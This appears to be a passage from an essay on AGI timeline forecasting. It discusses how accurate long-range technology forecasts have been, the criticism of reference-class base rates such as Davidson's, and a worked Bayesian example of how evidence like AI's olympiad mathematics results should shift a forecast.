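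Kott and Perconti think a more serious limitation is that they didn't count technologies that arrived but that nobody had predicted. If the forecasters had missed forty important inventions, their score would still be 76%. AI forecasters have recently made mostly this kind of mistake, expecting too little progress, so a high score on such a test wouldn't show that they had stopped.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that the studies by Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues, and Albright have many of the weaknesses that make it hard to learn from old long-range forecasts. He commissioned the researchers behind the Fye study to study long-range forecasts alone, but Open Philanthropy reports that the new study's results were also hard to learn from.

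Kott and Perconti are more confident in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), written for the NATO Defense College. They put accuracy at "76% or better" and recommend that NATO use long-term forecasts to guide its research. That is reasonable advice for sensors and guided weapons, but the paper gives NATO no good reason to be confident in a forecast that AGI will arrive within twenty years, or in one that it won't.

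### Whether the starting point still matters

Critics of base rates say that the choice of reference class determines the answer. Davidson's classes support probabilities from 0.6% to 14% for the next twenty years, and Laplace's rule gives 22%. One reader, commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's visual guide to Davidson's model, calls the model "useless", arguing that there is no clear first trial and so no sensible value for its chance of success. The objection has some force, since a year of AI research in 1957 has little in common with one in 2026.

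Another criticism is that the person in isolation has missed all the important evidence. Davidson himself says that nobody needs a base rate for the release of the next iPhone once Apple has announced the date. AI now does olympiad mathematics and writes most of the code at one leading company, and a forecaster who ignored this would discard most of what she knows. The essay *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* accuses Open Philanthropy of using bad AI timelines, reached by invalid methods, to guide its funding. The accusation covers the organisation's timelines in general, but Davidson's study carries a related risk, because readers could easily mistake his 8%, which he offers as a starting point, for a complete forecast.

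The best reason to start from a base rate is that forecasters then have to say how much their forecast depends on evidence about AI. Someone who says AGI is certain within five years and someone who dismisses it because earlier researchers failed both have to explain what evidence justifies moving so far from the historical rate.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability, shows how strong that evidence needs to be. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

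new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if AGI arrives by 2046 ÷ chance of seeing it if AGI doesn't)

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, and a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. Raising a forecast of AGI by 2046 from 20% to 50% therefore takes evidence that is four times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Suppose a forecaster had thought in 2020 that AI had an 80% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 if AGI was coming by 2046, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. When AI reached that standard in 2025, she should have raised her forecast from 20% to 50%.

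A sceptic might have given 60% and 40% instead, because computers have often mastered difficult intellectual tasks without becoming generally intelligent. The same evidence would be only 1.5 times as likely if AGI was coming as if it was not, and would raise the sceptic's estimate from 20% to 27%.

| Starting chance | Chance after evidence four times as likely if AGI is coming | Strength of evidence needed to reach 50% |
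|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 49 times |
| 5% | 17% | 19 times |
| 10% | 31% | 9 times |
| 20% | 50% | 4 times |

The choice of reference class matters, as critics say, but it matters less as the evidence gets stronger. If two forecasters start at 5% and 20% and then see evidence that is 19 times as likely if AGI is coming as if it is not, they will end at 50% and 83%, so both will think AGI is at least as likely as not.

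Counting similar results separately can make the evidence look stronger than it is. After the olympiad result, a high score on another mathematics test is much less surprising, whether or not AGI is near. If the forecaster at 50% treats that score, too, as four times as likely if AGI is near, she will move to 80%. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, she should move to 55%.
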